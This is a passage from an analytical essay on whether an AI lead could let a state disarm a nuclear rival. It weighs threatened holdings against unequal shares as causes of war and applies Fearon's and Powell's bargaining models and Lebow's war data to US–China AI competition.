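Fearon objects that in debates about superintelligence and deterrence, people can answer any proposed countermeasure by imagining an AI that defeats it. He compares this to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along, and therefore asks what no AI could do.

AI would be limited by the laws of physics and the information it had. If a commander chose each truck's route by coin toss, no AI could predict the route, although sensors might still see the truck once it moved. New weapons would also require thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. Fearon concludes that AI could not give a leader high confidence in a first strike against well-protected forces, and that a near-perfect defense is even less likely.

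Winter-Levy relies partly on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who thinks AI could make deception more effective and argues that merging sensor data well enough for a splendid first strike may be impossible for any computer, however powerful. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. He and Lalwani make the more modest claim that the attacker has to get everything right at once, while the defender only has to create enough doubt.

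North Korea shows that wealth alone does not defeat a nuclear deterrent. But nobody has been able to reliably find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, so we can't infer from this example what would happen if the richer side could. Fearon's answer to this possibility assumes that the defender would have time to adapt.

### The build-up against the countermeasures

Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead would take two to five years to build what it needs for a disarming strike. The rival would add decoys and missiles during that time, but he expects the leading state's better AI to help it answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could produce the next.

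But he estimates that the United States is only about seven months ahead of China in AI. If the gap stayed that small, China would have equivalent AI long before the Americans finished building. His forecast depends on the lead growing, which he thinks is fairly likely because AI will help improve AI and governments will guard its secrets more closely.

Rivals would notice a build-up on this scale, but Winter-Levy points out that they might not notice if the leader suddenly became able to find submarines by using better software on data it already had. The greatest danger may therefore come from a breakthrough in analysis that makes existing American weapons more effective before China knows it needs to respond.

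The last twenty years show that a rival can respond to a threat that develops slowly. *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (Lieber and Press, Foreign Affairs, 2006) argued that mutual assured destruction was ending, partly because Russia's arsenal was decaying and China's was staying small. China's arsenal has since grown. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) expected it to double from about 350 to 700 deliverable warheads within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. China may have had several reasons for this expansion, however, and AI could leave a rival much less time to respond.

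*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between Pimpale's and Fearon's. It argues that nuclear weapons give a state time, but that this helps only if the state can develop its own AI. The United States probably could not disarm China, which has an AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has a much larger arsenal but hardly any AI industry, so it might slowly become too weak to resist even if nobody attacked it. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm or pressure. On this view, only a very large lead over China would be decisive, and the United States does not have one today.

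### Acceptable losses and untested systems

Strategists disagree about the value of an imperfect strike. One school holds that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal accomplishes little, because the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the attacker. The other favors damage limitation, which has long been American policy, and sees an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Its supporters add that a state that can limit damage to itself can make more credible threats, which might bring some of the benefits of a DSA without a war.

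Pimpale thinks much would depend on whether leaders could tolerate losing "a city or two", and that authoritarian governments or those already at war might. By contrast, the "optimists" described in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), believe even a vulnerable arsenal strongly deters attacks. Automation could make leaders less cautious. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that a state could restore destroyed AI systems from backups. The post's author replies that leaders whose economy no longer needed workers would have one less reason to protect them.

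Leaders might also hesitate because of how many people they would kill. A traditional attack on silos would probably kill millions in the target country, largely through radioactive fallout. Pimpale argues that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads and reduce the deaths to tens of thousands. That would remove one restraint on a first strike without making it more likely to succeed.

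A leader who would accept some losses would still need to know how large they might be. Suppose the attacker ran 100 realistic trials of its method for destroying a launcher and all of them worked. It could then be 95 percent confident, by a standard statistical rule, only that the method failed less than about 3 percent of the time. With a 3 percent failure rate, the chance of destroying all 100 launchers would be about 5 percent. To show that the method worked 99.99 percent of the time, the rate needed in the last row of the table, the attacker would have to run about 30,000 trials without a failure.

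An attacker could rehearse parts of the strike. Its navy can follow a rival's submarines for years and check how often it loses them. But the rival may save its best decoys for a war, and nobody can rehearse the whole strike. Lalwani asks how a president would react to being told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Most presidents would probably ask how anyone could be sure.

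### When the vulnerability is only imagined

A government that wrongly believes it is about to lose its deterrent may act as if the threat were real. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, regardless of what it can do. Military secrecy makes these beliefs hard to correct. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes "trust gaps" between what AI can do and what people think it can do.

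The leader can create such fears without planning an attack. According to ScienceBlog, an earlier RAND paper that Geist co-wrote warned that states might seek a first-strike capability only to gain bargaining power. Their rivals could not be sure that bargaining was the only purpose.

A frightened government might rely more on launching its missiles on warning, let more officers order a launch, or build a new version of Dead Hand. Goldstein and Salib consider such steps extraordinarily dangerous because they raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, but a system designed to retaliate without waiting for human judgment might have launched.

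## Whether states fight over threatened holdings or unequal shares

A government that fears a disarming strike fears losing what it already has. Would it still fight if its nuclear forces were safe and its only complaint was that a rival was getting nearly all the new wealth? One view is that a satisfied power, meaning one that could achieve most of its aims with modest resources, would tolerate a rival's larger share if the rival could not use it to take what the satisfied power already has.

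This view has four premises:

- Further wealth matters less and less to a state that already has plenty.
- Losing everything would be very bad.
- War carries a risk of losing everything.
- A large enough share of new wealth would let a rival inflict that loss.

The last premise depends on how much an attacker would lose and whether nuclear arsenals would survive the attack. If a state's second-strike capability is secure, the premise may be false, and if so, on this view, the state will put up with the unequal division.

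### How much risk the poorer side would accept

A utility function describes how much somebody values different amounts of a resource. Let the utility of *x* units be *x*/(1 + *x*), which rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1. Two states each hold 1 unit, which gives each a utility of 0.5. Then one state gains 90 new units and the other gains 10. The poorer state now has 11 units and a utility of 11/12, or about 0.92. An equal split of the 100 new units would have given it 51 units and a utility of 51/52, or about 0.98.

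Suppose the poorer state could fight for an equal split, with a chance *p* of losing everything. Fighting is worthwhile only if

(1 − *p*) × 51/52 > 11/12

so the state would accept a risk of at most 6.5 percent.

If the unequal split also gives the richer state a 50 percent chance of seizing everything the poorer one has, accepting the split is worth only half as much to the poorer state. It would then run up to a 53 percent risk of not surviving a war if survival would end the threat and secure an equal split. It would run up to a 50 percent risk just to end the threat, so the prospect of an equal split adds only about three percentage points.

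These results depend on how many resources a state needs to be satisfied. In the function above, one unit of resources gives a state half of the maximum satisfaction. The table shows the results when reaching half takes more than one unit.

| Units that provide half of all possible satisfaction | Highest risk accepted for an equal split | Highest risk accepted for an equal split and an end to the threat |
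|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 53% |
| 10 | 37% | 69% |
| 100 | 71% | 85% |
| No limit (utility is linear) | 78% | 89% |

A state with linear utility values each new unit as much as the one before. It would accept a 78 percent risk for fairness alone, but only a 50 percent risk to end the threat. For the threat to matter more than the share, a state must get half of all possible satisfaction from the first 19 units or so. If the chance of seizure were only 10 percent, it would have to get half from the first 1.6 units. The threat therefore matters more only if it is serious and the state can satisfy its aims with fairly few units.

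A state can also lose a war without losing everything. Germany and Japan surrendered in 1945 and were occupied, but both were among the world's richest countries a generation later. If defeat left the poorer state with half its original unit, the risk it would accept for an equal split would rise from 6.5 percent to about 10 percent. A large nuclear war would come closer to the total loss that the example assumes.

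The weakest premise is probably that each additional unit of wealth matters less than the last. This is plausible for wealth that people consume, but the value of weapons depends on how many the other side has. A state with 11 units of wealth might have all the hospitals it wants and still be unable to defend them against a state with 91.

### Relative gains and the price of force

In the 1980s, scholars known as neoliberal institutionalists argued that states could cooperate despite anarchy, because each cares mostly about its own gains and institutions can help it detect cheating. Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that they had misunderstood how anarchy discourages cooperation. Even if nobody cheats, a state may refuse a deal that makes it richer because the deal makes its partner richer still. Grieco expressed the value of a deal to a state as

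*V* − *r*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *r* is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. (He used a different letter for *r*.) If the state gains 10 and its partner 90, the deal is worth 10 − 80*r*, so the state refuses it when *r* is greater than 0.125.

Grieco attributes this sensitivity to states' fear of losing what they have. The Open University, in teaching material on relations between China and the United States, quotes him as saying that states are "driven by an interest in survival". He expected *r* to be larger when the partner was an old adversary or could easily turn its gains into military strength. By the same reasoning, *r* should be close to zero if the partner could never use its gains against the state, but Grieco doubted that states could count on this, since a friend may later become an enemy. His theory therefore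 differs from the threatened-holdings view mainly over whether any protection could be good enough to make a state stop watching its rival's share.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. If two of three equal states make a deal that gives one of them 4 units and the other 6, the state that gets 4 falls behind its partner by 2 but moves ahead of the third state by 4. If it refuses, its partner may make the same deal with the third state and leave it behind both. Snidal concluded that relative gains could not support the realists' general pessimism about cooperation, although they might affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate. The United States and China, as the only two AI-enabled superpowers, are close to the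 two-state case, in which relative gains matter most.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, asked why states would care about relative gains. The states in his model want only to be as well off as possible, however well others do. But a state that gains more from cooperation may be able to use its advantage to attack. If the losses from war are large enough to rule this out, states can accept unequal gains. If the losses are small, states have to care about the gap, because it affects what they will be able to keep. States have the same preferences in both cases but face different constraints.

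In a simplified example, two states each control half of a territory, and one now has 91 units of resources while the other has 11. The richer state's chance of winning a war for the whole territory equals its share of their combined resources, or 89 percent. If its losses from fighting are equivalent to 20 percent of the territory, an attack leaves it with 69 percent on average, so it has reason to attack. If its losses are equivalent to 40 percent, it can expect only 49 percent and does better to keep its half. Nuclear weapons increase these losses, and offense-dominant weapons reduce them.

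Powell (1996) reached the related conclusion that the probability of war depends on the disparity between how states currently divide the benefits and how power is distributed. When the two roughly match, neither side could gain enough by force to make fighting worthwhile. If two superpowers are unequal, the faster state might therefore be the one that wants to change the division. The slower state would still hold the land and influence it acquired when the two were equal, which would now be more than it had the power to protect.

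*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a post on a political science blog, objects that the division of a good is always relative. Its example is a dispute between India and China in which China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted, whatever goodwill followed. This is true of goods in fixed supply, such as a strip of land, because one side can only gain a larger share if the other loses some of its own. But new wealth can leave both sides with more than they had. The distinction between absolute and relative gains would again be less clear in space if the first country to arrive could claim nearly everything.

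### Loss aversion and the balance of threat

Loss aversion is another reason to expect threats to matter more than shares. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people gave losses a little over twice the weight of equal gains. If the leaders in the worked example measured gains and losses from the one unit they started with and weighted losses this way, the risk they would accept for an equal split would fall from 6.5 percent to 4 percent. The risk they would accept for a war that also ended the threat would fall only from 53 percent to 52 percent.

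However, loss aversion depends on what leaders count as theirs. If they came to feel entitled to half of the new wealth, receiving a tenth would feel like a loss, and they would again accept a risk of 6.5 percent. The political scientist Jack Levy points out that people get used to gains faster than to losses. After a conquest, the conqueror may soon see the land as its own while the previous owner still wants it back, so each believes it is defending its own land. Most of the experiments involve individuals and small sums, so they are only indirect evidence of how governments decide whether to go to war.

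How states choose their allies is more direct evidence. According to the traditional theory of the balance of power, states join together against whichever state is strongest. Stephen Walt argued in 1985 that they join together against whichever seems most threatening. In his balance of threat theory, the danger a state poses depends on four things:

- its total resources, including population and economic strength
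- how close it is
- its ability to attack
- how aggressive its intentions appear to be

Walt's best evidence comes from the Cold War. The United States was stronger than the Soviet Union, yet more states allied with the United States because they considered the Soviet Union more aggressive. American dominance in the 1990s did not provoke a rival alliance. Many governments seem to have accepted an enormous American share of the world's wealth and military strength because they did not expect the United States to conquer them. But the United States also offered its allies trade and protection, and some governments may have stayed out of opposing coalitions because resistance looked hopeless.

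Walt's theory is only limited reassurance for a state that is falling behind, because a rival's larger share of resources is one of the four sources of threat. AI could help the rival turn those resources into a second source, the ability to attack, and could also make distance less of a protection. Much would then depend on the rival's intentions, which can change with its government.

### Fairness, status and aims without limit

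Experiments also support the view that unequal shares alone can cause conflict. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Somebody who cared only about money would accept any offer, but in many experiments since 1982 people have rejected offers below 20 percent about half the time. Many people would therefore refuse a 90–10 division.

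These refusals become rarer when more money is at stake. Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran the game in villages in northeast India with sums worth up to about 1,600 hours of work. Almost nobody rejected an offer when the sum was largest, although many offers were low. Sally Blount found in 1995 that people also accept less when a random device makes the offer instead of another player. Similarly, a government might resent a rival's larger share less if that share came from luck or hard work than if the rival had deliberately held the government back, for example with export controls.

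A player who rejects an offer gives up a windfall, whereas a state that starts a war also risks what it already had. The experiments are therefore better evidence that an aggrieved state would retaliate in ways that also hurt it than that it would start a war. Such a state could refuse to trade, withhold minerals or sabotage data centers, and any of these might lead to a war it had not planned.

Status may be a stronger motive. Lebow argues in *The Past and Future of War* that people want esteem and that many get it through their country's successes. He says governments have spent heavily for prestige on things such as colonies, national airlines and space exploration, often without expecting a profit. Growth cannot satisfy everyone's desire for rank, because only one state can be first. Lebow also disputes that leaders are always more willing to take risks to avoid losses than to make gains.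 He thinks leaders who seek honor take equally high risks for either.

Leaders in the worked example would accept much more risk if they also cared about status. Suppose they add their state's share of all resources, as a number between 0 and 1, to the utility they get from the resources it has. The unequal split is then worth about 1.02 to them and the equal split about 1.48. They would accept a 31 percent risk of losing everything to get an equal split, compared with 6.5 percent before, even though the rival threatens nothing they own.

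Other leaders may have aims that no amount of wealth would satisfy. A government that wanted as many people as possible to live under its religion or political system might value the thousandth new settlement as much as the first. Its utility would be close to linear, and it would fight for a larger share even if its rival were harmless. It might also regard the rival's share as bad, because the rival would use it to spread a system the government hates. The threatened-holdings view does not apply to such states, since they are not satisfied powers.

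Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski introduced in 1958, gives two main conditions that make war likely: a challenger reaches rough equality with the leading state, and it is dissatisfied with the international order and its share of the benefits. *War and Power*, a set of university lecture notes, defines a power transition as a rising challenger overtaking a dominant but declining nation, and observes that such shifts lead to war only some of the time. On Organski's account, the United States overtook Britain without a war because it was largely content with the order Britain had built.

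The unequal-shares view implies that a leading state makes war less likely by pulling further ahead, because no challenger can then hope to win. The threatened-holdings view implies that war becomes more likely once the lead is large enough for the leader to disarm or conquer its rival. It is hard to test one view against the other by measuring dissatisfaction, because researchers have looked for it in a state's alliances and unusual military build-ups, and a state afraid of losing what it has would also seek allies and arm itself.

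### What started the wars since 1648

In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), Lebow studied which motives have led states to start wars. He counted as a war any conflict between states that killed more than 1,000 people. He included only wars involving a great power, a rising power or a dominant power (a great power that contemporaries considered much stronger than the rest). This gave him 94 wars out of roughly 150. Some had more than one motive, so he recorded 107 motives.

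| Motive | Times recorded | Share of the 107 motives | Share of the 94 wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 62 | 58% | 66% |
| Security | 19 | 18% | 20% |
| Revenge | 11 | 10% | 12% |
| Interest (wealth) | 8 | 7% | 9% |
| Other | 7 | 7% | 7% |

Lebow describes standing as the motive for "62 wars, or 58 percent of the total", but 58 percent is its share of the motives. Standing played a part in about two-thirds of the wars. He also gives inconsistent counts of wars (93 and 94), initiators (107 and 120) and wars over security (18 and 19), but the differences are too small to affect the ranking.

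The way he coded the wars matters more. He attributes a war to security if leaders started it to preserve their state's territory, independence or regime, which are most of what a state already holds. Fear for these holdings explains only about a fifth of the wars in his count. Adding wars of revenge, which were nearly always attempts to recover lost territory, would raise that share, but it would still be well below the share for standing. Wealth explains even fewer wars than security does. The count therefore favors a version of the unequal-shares view in which leaders care about rank rather than money itself.

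The count covers only the motives of states that started wars, which Lebow acknowledges is part of the reason the figure for security is low. Lebow (2013), in *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security or material interests*, adds that security was a primary concern of every state that was attacked. Leaving out the defenders matters less when asking whether a frightened state would strike first, since that state would be starting the war. But the count also leaves out crises that ended peacefully, so it cannot show how often a threat or a loss of status leads to war.

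Motives are also hard to determine from historical records. Moody, reviewing *Why Nations Fight*, calls the analysis subjective and doubts that anyone can reliably establish from secondary sources why leaders went to war centuries ago. Lebow says that because he was trying to demonstrate the importance of standing, he favored other motives when a case was unclear. For the First World War, he gave security equal weight although he thought standing mattered more. That precaution helps, but a coder who expected security to dominate might still have classified many of the wars differently.

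Lebow's data contain very few wars of the kind that a superpower with a growing lead might face. Dominant and rising powers fought each other only twice, including in the Korean War. In 1950 the American economy was about six times the size of China's, according to Angus Maddison's estimates, and only the United States had nuclear weapons. China intervened because American-led forces had crossed into North Korea and advanced toward the Chinese border, not because of this inequality. Lebow attributes the decision to a wish to protect Manchuria and the Communist revolution. The historian Chen Jian argues that Mao Zedong also hoped to promote revolution abroad and restore China's standing, so fear was not the only motive even in this case.

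The decline of wars over wealth supports part of the threatened-holdings view. Lebow finds that most of these wars took place in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when leaders thought the world's wealth was finite, so one state could become richer only at another's expense. They became rare as leaders came to believe that trade and investment benefit both sides. *Why Nations Still Fight* (Lebow 2025) also finds that very few uses of force since 1945 had economic motives. AI-driven growth should make such wars rarer still, unless governments come to believe that some essential resource is running out or that the first country to reach it will keep it forever.

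In the newer book, Lebow finds serious miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of the uses of force since 1945 and says that leaders often made no real attempt to weigh losses against gains. A government seeking a fairer division might therefore run a far higher risk than the worked example's 6.5 percent without realizing it.

### The "have-not" powers of the 1930s

Germany, Italy and Japan complained in the 1930s that they were "have-not" powers, because Britain, France and the United States controlled most of the world's colonies and raw materials. In 1918 the future Japanese prime minister Konoe Fumimaro had written that the peace Britain and America wanted would preserve an unfair distribution. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. Japanese officials disagreed about whether the ratio left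 their country unsafe or merely insulted it. Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty.

The Great Depression made it more dangerous for a country to have a small share of the world's resources. After the United States raised its tariffs in 1930 and Britain gave preference to its own empire in 1932, countries without empires could no longer be sure of selling enough abroad to pay for imported food and fuel. German leaders also remembered the Allied blockade of the First World War, when hundreds of thousands of civilians died from hunger and disease. Some of the demand for a larger share therefore came from fear of what an enemy could do to a country that depended on imports.

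This explanation fits Italy's conquest of Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936 poorly. Ethiopia did not threaten Italy, and the conquest cost far more than Italy was likely to earn there. Mussolini wanted an empire and revenge for Italy's defeat by Ethiopia in 1896, which fits Lebow's emphasis on standing and revenge.

Hitler's Germany fits neither view well. In March 1938 the British ambassador suggested letting Germany help run colonial territory in Africa, and Hitler showed little interest. The Munich agreement gave him the Sudetenland that September, and less than six months later his army occupied Prague. A fairer share did not satisfy him, and a guarantee of Germany's existing borders would not have either, because he wanted to conquer a vast territory in the east and remove much of its population. Lebow classes his wars as "other" because, in Lebow's view, they defy rational explanation.

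Britain behaved much more like a satisfied power. It accepted German rearmament, the return of troops to the Rhineland and the annexation of Austria. It guaranteed Poland's independence only after the occupation of Prague showed that Hitler wanted more than to unite Germans in one state. Britain's own territory was no more exposed than a month earlier, but its leaders had changed their minds about his intentions. This supports Walt's theory, although Britain had also been rearming and was more ready to fight by then.

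### Japan's decision of 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and relied on the United States for about four-fifths of its oil. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, Washington froze Japan's assets, which in practice cut off the oil. Japan had enough oil in reserve for about two years, or less in a major war. Its leaders then decided to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies and to attack the American fleet, which could have interfered.

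Japan's leaders knew that their odds against the United States were poor. The American economy was more than five times the size of Japan's, and Admiral Nagano Osami, the head of the naval general staff, had told the emperor in July that he could not be sure of winning. At a conference on 5 November, Prime Minister Tojo Hideki said he feared that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it did nothing. He feared losing both military power and rank.

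Lebow codes the attack as a war of security but says the classification is open to dispute. He adds that Japan created the dilemma itself, since there would have been no embargo if it had not invaded China in its attempt to dominate Asia. On this reading, Japan first wanted a larger share and then had to fight to protect what it had taken. One could also argue that fear came first, because many army officers had concluded from the First World War that a country without its own raw materials would lose the next war.

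The negotiations provide some evidence of which motive was stronger. In November Japan offered to leave southern Indochina if the United States restored the oil supply and stopped obstructing a Japanese settlement with China. On 26 November the United States replied by asking Japan to withdraw from all of Indochina and China. It did not demand Japan's home islands, Korea or Taiwan, so a government concerned only with its independence could have left China and bought oil again. Tojo objected that withdrawal would throw away the results of a long war and endanger Japan's control of Manchuria and Korea. His government feared losing existing holdings, but many of them were recent conquests.

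Japan was not a satisfied power in 1941, so its example does not show that a satisfied power would fight over an unequal share. It also does not show that protecting a state's holdings would keep the peace, since the other side may refuse to recognize some of them. This problem could arise again over Taiwan. Beijing regards the island as part of China and would see its permanent separation as a loss, while people who consider it independent would see a takeover as a conquest.

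### How to tell the two apart

The best evidence would come from cases in which a rival's share grew but the threat did not. Japan's rapid growth up to the 1980s comes close. Many Americans resented it, and Washington pressed Tokyo to limit its exports and buy more American computer chips. In 1990 the economist Robert Reich reported asking groups of Americans to choose between a future in which the American economy grew by 25 percent and Japan's by 75 percent, and one in which America's grew by 8 percent and Japan's by about 10 percent. Most groups other than economists preferred the slower growth. Yet the United States went on defending Japan and never came close to fighting it. Americans cared about shares, but without a military threat the result was a trade dispute. But Japan was an ally with American troops on its soil, so this is only a weak guide to how a rival superpower would behave.

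A sharper test would change one factor while holding the other constant. Suppose the United States took 90 percent of the new wealth but accepted limits that made China's territory and nuclear forces demonstrably safe. If states fight over threatened holdings, Beijing would slow its military build-up and accept the unequal division. If it kept preparing for war until it got more chips, energy or territory, that would be evidence that states fight over unequal shares. In the reverse test, the two countries would share the wealth equally, but the United States would make a breakthrough in finding submarines. If Beijing then became more willing to fight, unequal shares could not be the reason.

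A government's private requests would also help show its motive, especially if it has to give something up to get what it asks for. A frightened government should be willing to give up some future wealth for inspections or limits on missile defense, while one that wanted equality or rank should be willing to accept weaker protection for a larger share. Public statements are less reliable, because a government that wants more has good reason to claim that it is only defending itself.

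## Why a state that expects to be dominated might attack first

Suppose China's leaders became convinced that the United States would be able to disarm China within two years. They could attack before then, but a deal should suit both countries better than a war between nuclear powers. Why might the two countries fail to reach one?

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states go to war at all. War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so there is nearly always some division that both would prefer to fighting. For example, if each of two states would win half the time, an equal split gives each as much as it could expect from a war and spares both the losses. Fearon found two reasons why sensible governments might still fight.

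Each government knows things about its own strength and determination that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. He meant it, but German leaders gave the warning little weight because they expected Russia to say the same thing if it were bluffing.

The other is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. This can happen even if neither side is mistaken about anything. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's argument to AI, considers commitment problems the greater danger before one state develops superintelligence.

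### What a rising state can credibly offer

In Patell and Guest's model, a threatened rival can only fight or wait. Fearon's model also lets the rising state offer concessions to avoid war. A simplified version of Fearon's model shows when those concessions prevent an attack.

Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 every year, such as the income from a disputed region. Each values next year's benefit at only 0.9 as much as this year's. Economists call this number the discount factor, δ. Receiving the whole benefit every year forever is then worth

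*V* = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) = 10

One of the states is declining. If it fights now, it has a probability *p* of winning the whole benefit forever, which is worth *V*, and otherwise gets nothing. It loses *c* from fighting whether or not it wins, so the expected value of fighting is *pV* − *c*.

If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most the whole of this year's benefit, which is worth 1. By next year the declining state's chance of winning will have fallen by *D*. From then on, the rising state will offer only as much as the declining state could get by fighting, which is (*p* − *D*)*V* − *c*, or nothing if that number is negative. The declining state therefore attacks now if

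*pV* − *c* > 1 + δ × max(0, (*p* − *D*)*V* − *c*)

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers in the brackets. In each case below, the declining state has an even chance of winning today.

| Fall in its chance of winning (*D*) | Cost of war (*c*) | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 3 | 3.25 | Peace |
| 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | War |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Peace |

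If the declining state's chance of winning a war is about to fall from 50% to 10% and fighting would reduce its payoff by 2, war breaks out even though the rising state offers everything it can this year. An equal split forever would be worth 5 to each state, while fighting now would be worth only 3 to each if war also reduced the rising state's payoff by 2. But both governments know that the rising state could dictate terms a year later, so the declining state can't rely on a promise of an equal split.

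The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. With a war cost of 2, the declining state attacks if its chance of winning would fall by more than about 8 points in a single year. If the 40-point fall were spread evenly over eight years, the state would lose 5 points a year and would never attack. An intelligence explosion would be dangerous partly because it could compress a shift in power that would otherwise take decades into a year or two.

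Fearon stresses that a declining state may attack even if it does not expect to be invaded, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. He gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it could not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great influence over the price of oil.

The model also bears on whether states fight over threatened holdings or unequal shares. A guaranteed minimum share could prevent the war, but a larger share today could not, because the rising state is already offering all of today's benefit. If the declining state were sure of keeping a quarter of the benefit every year, waiting would be worth at least 3.25, and it would accept that small but secure share rather than attack, however far its military chances fell. The model assumes that each side cares only about how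 much it gets, so this result might not hold for a state that cared about rank.

Nuclear weapons raise the cost of war. At a cost of 4.5, the declining state would gain less by fighting than it would get from a single year of waiting, so no later fall in its chances would justify an attack. A government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent would have to fight while its rival could still retaliate, and an all-out attack might be as bad as the outcome it was meant to prevent. A limited attack, such as sabotage or a strike on data centers, would look more attractive if the government thought it could keep the war small.

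### How much a rising state could promise

Under the more general rule in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the states save by avoiding war. The example above assumes that the rising state keeps everything that peace saves, whereas Powell considers the most it could credibly give up.

After the 40-point fall, the rising state could expect 7 from a war, after subtracting its own cost of 2. It would accept no less than 7 in a settlement, but the declining state might hold it to exactly that and keep 3. Waiting would then be worth 1 + 0.9 × 3, or 3.7, so the declining state would not attack. Its chance of winning would have to fall by about 48 points, instead of 8, for attacking to be worthwhile. The commitment problem is therefore much less severe if a later war would hurt the stronger state too and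 the weaker one can bargain hard.

The rising state could also give up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that in the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains, so nobody had a reason to attack them. This works only if the state can hand over or limit that strength and others can check that it has done so.

Powell adds a cause of war that requires no shift in power. Deterrence costs money every year, and a state might fight to end the expense. In his model, if two patient states spend 10 percent of their combined resources on arms, at least one prefers war whenever fighting would permanently destroy less than 10 percent of those resources. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. A nuclear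 war would destroy far more than 10 percent, but an arms race between two states undergoing industrial explosions could also take a far larger share of each economy than military spending does today.

### Concessions that make the other side stronger

States often bargain over sources of strength, such as territory, oil or computer chips. One might expect a state to refuse any such concession, since each one makes its rival strong enough to demand the next.

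Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, finds that states can avoid war even when each concession weakens the state that makes it. In his model, two states divide territory year after year, and each one's chance of winning a war depends on how much it holds. They never fight if neither is risk-seeking, they can divide the territory into pieces of any size, and a small transfer changes the military odds only slightly. The stronger state always demands little enough that the other would rather yield than fight. Strategists call this salami tactics, because the stronger state takes territory one thin slice at a time.

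How far the slicing goes depends on how much extra territory improves a state's chances in a war. If it helps only a little, the two sides settle into a rough balance, but if it helps a great deal, the larger state gradually takes nearly everything. Fearon calls the second condition offense dominance, although he means the military effect of extra resources, not the relative cost of attack. A slower-growing superpower could therefore end up dominated without fighting ever having been worthwhile.

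War becomes possible when a small transfer would sharply change a state's chance of winning. Suppose a rival demands 2 percent of a disputed region. Losing that land would do the state far less harm than a war. But if the land contains the only mountain pass, and losing it would cut the state's chance of winning from 50 percent to 10 percent, the state faces the same 40-point fall as before, and it fights.

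Fearon's 1995 article gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to hand over some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defense of Leningrad. One of Finland's main reasons was that it did not trust him to stop there. The Soviet Union attacked that November. Besides the islands, Stalin had asked for land near Leningrad and a naval base.

Powell doubts that small jumps in the odds of winning matter much. In Fearon's model, any jump can cause war if the states are patient enough, because war is a one-time loss that is small compared with the benefits of an endless future. In Powell's version, if war permanently destroyed a fifth of the benefit, the odds would have to jump by at least 25 percentage points to cause war, and a river or a ridge rarely changes them that much.

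AI could produce jumps of that size. Two governments could divide ordinary chips or electricity in small steps, and a state might tolerate receiving slightly less each year. It would have a much stronger reason to refuse if one more shipment would let its rival start an intelligence explosion first, or if a concession in space would let its rival land the first self-copying machines. Neither government could be sure where such a threshold lay, so each might treat an ordinary concession as the decisive one.

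### Preventive and preemptive war

All these wars would be preventive rather than preemptive. A preemptive war is one that a government starts because it thinks its rival is about to attack. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq was still years from having a bomb. Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, after Egypt had moved troops to the border, is the usual example of preemption, though historians disagree about whether Egypt intended to attack.

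Fearon compares preemption to the situation of two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose each of two states would win 70 percent of the time if it struck first and 30 percent if it struck second, and each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. Striking first is then worth 60 percent of the prize to either state, and no peaceful division can give both that much. If each would instead lose the equivalent of a quarter of the prize, striking first would be worth only 45 percent, and both would prefer an equal split to attacking.

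He doubts that this logic alone has caused a war. European leaders in 1914 overestimated the value of attacking first, but they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. A first-strike advantage is more likely to make some other dispute harder to settle. Preventive motives seem more common to him, and he quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

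Powell sees the same mechanism in preventive and preemptive war. A state that waits gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. The fears behind preventive war can build over years of negotiation, but a government that expects an attack within hours has almost no time to find out whether it is right.

### Germany in 1914

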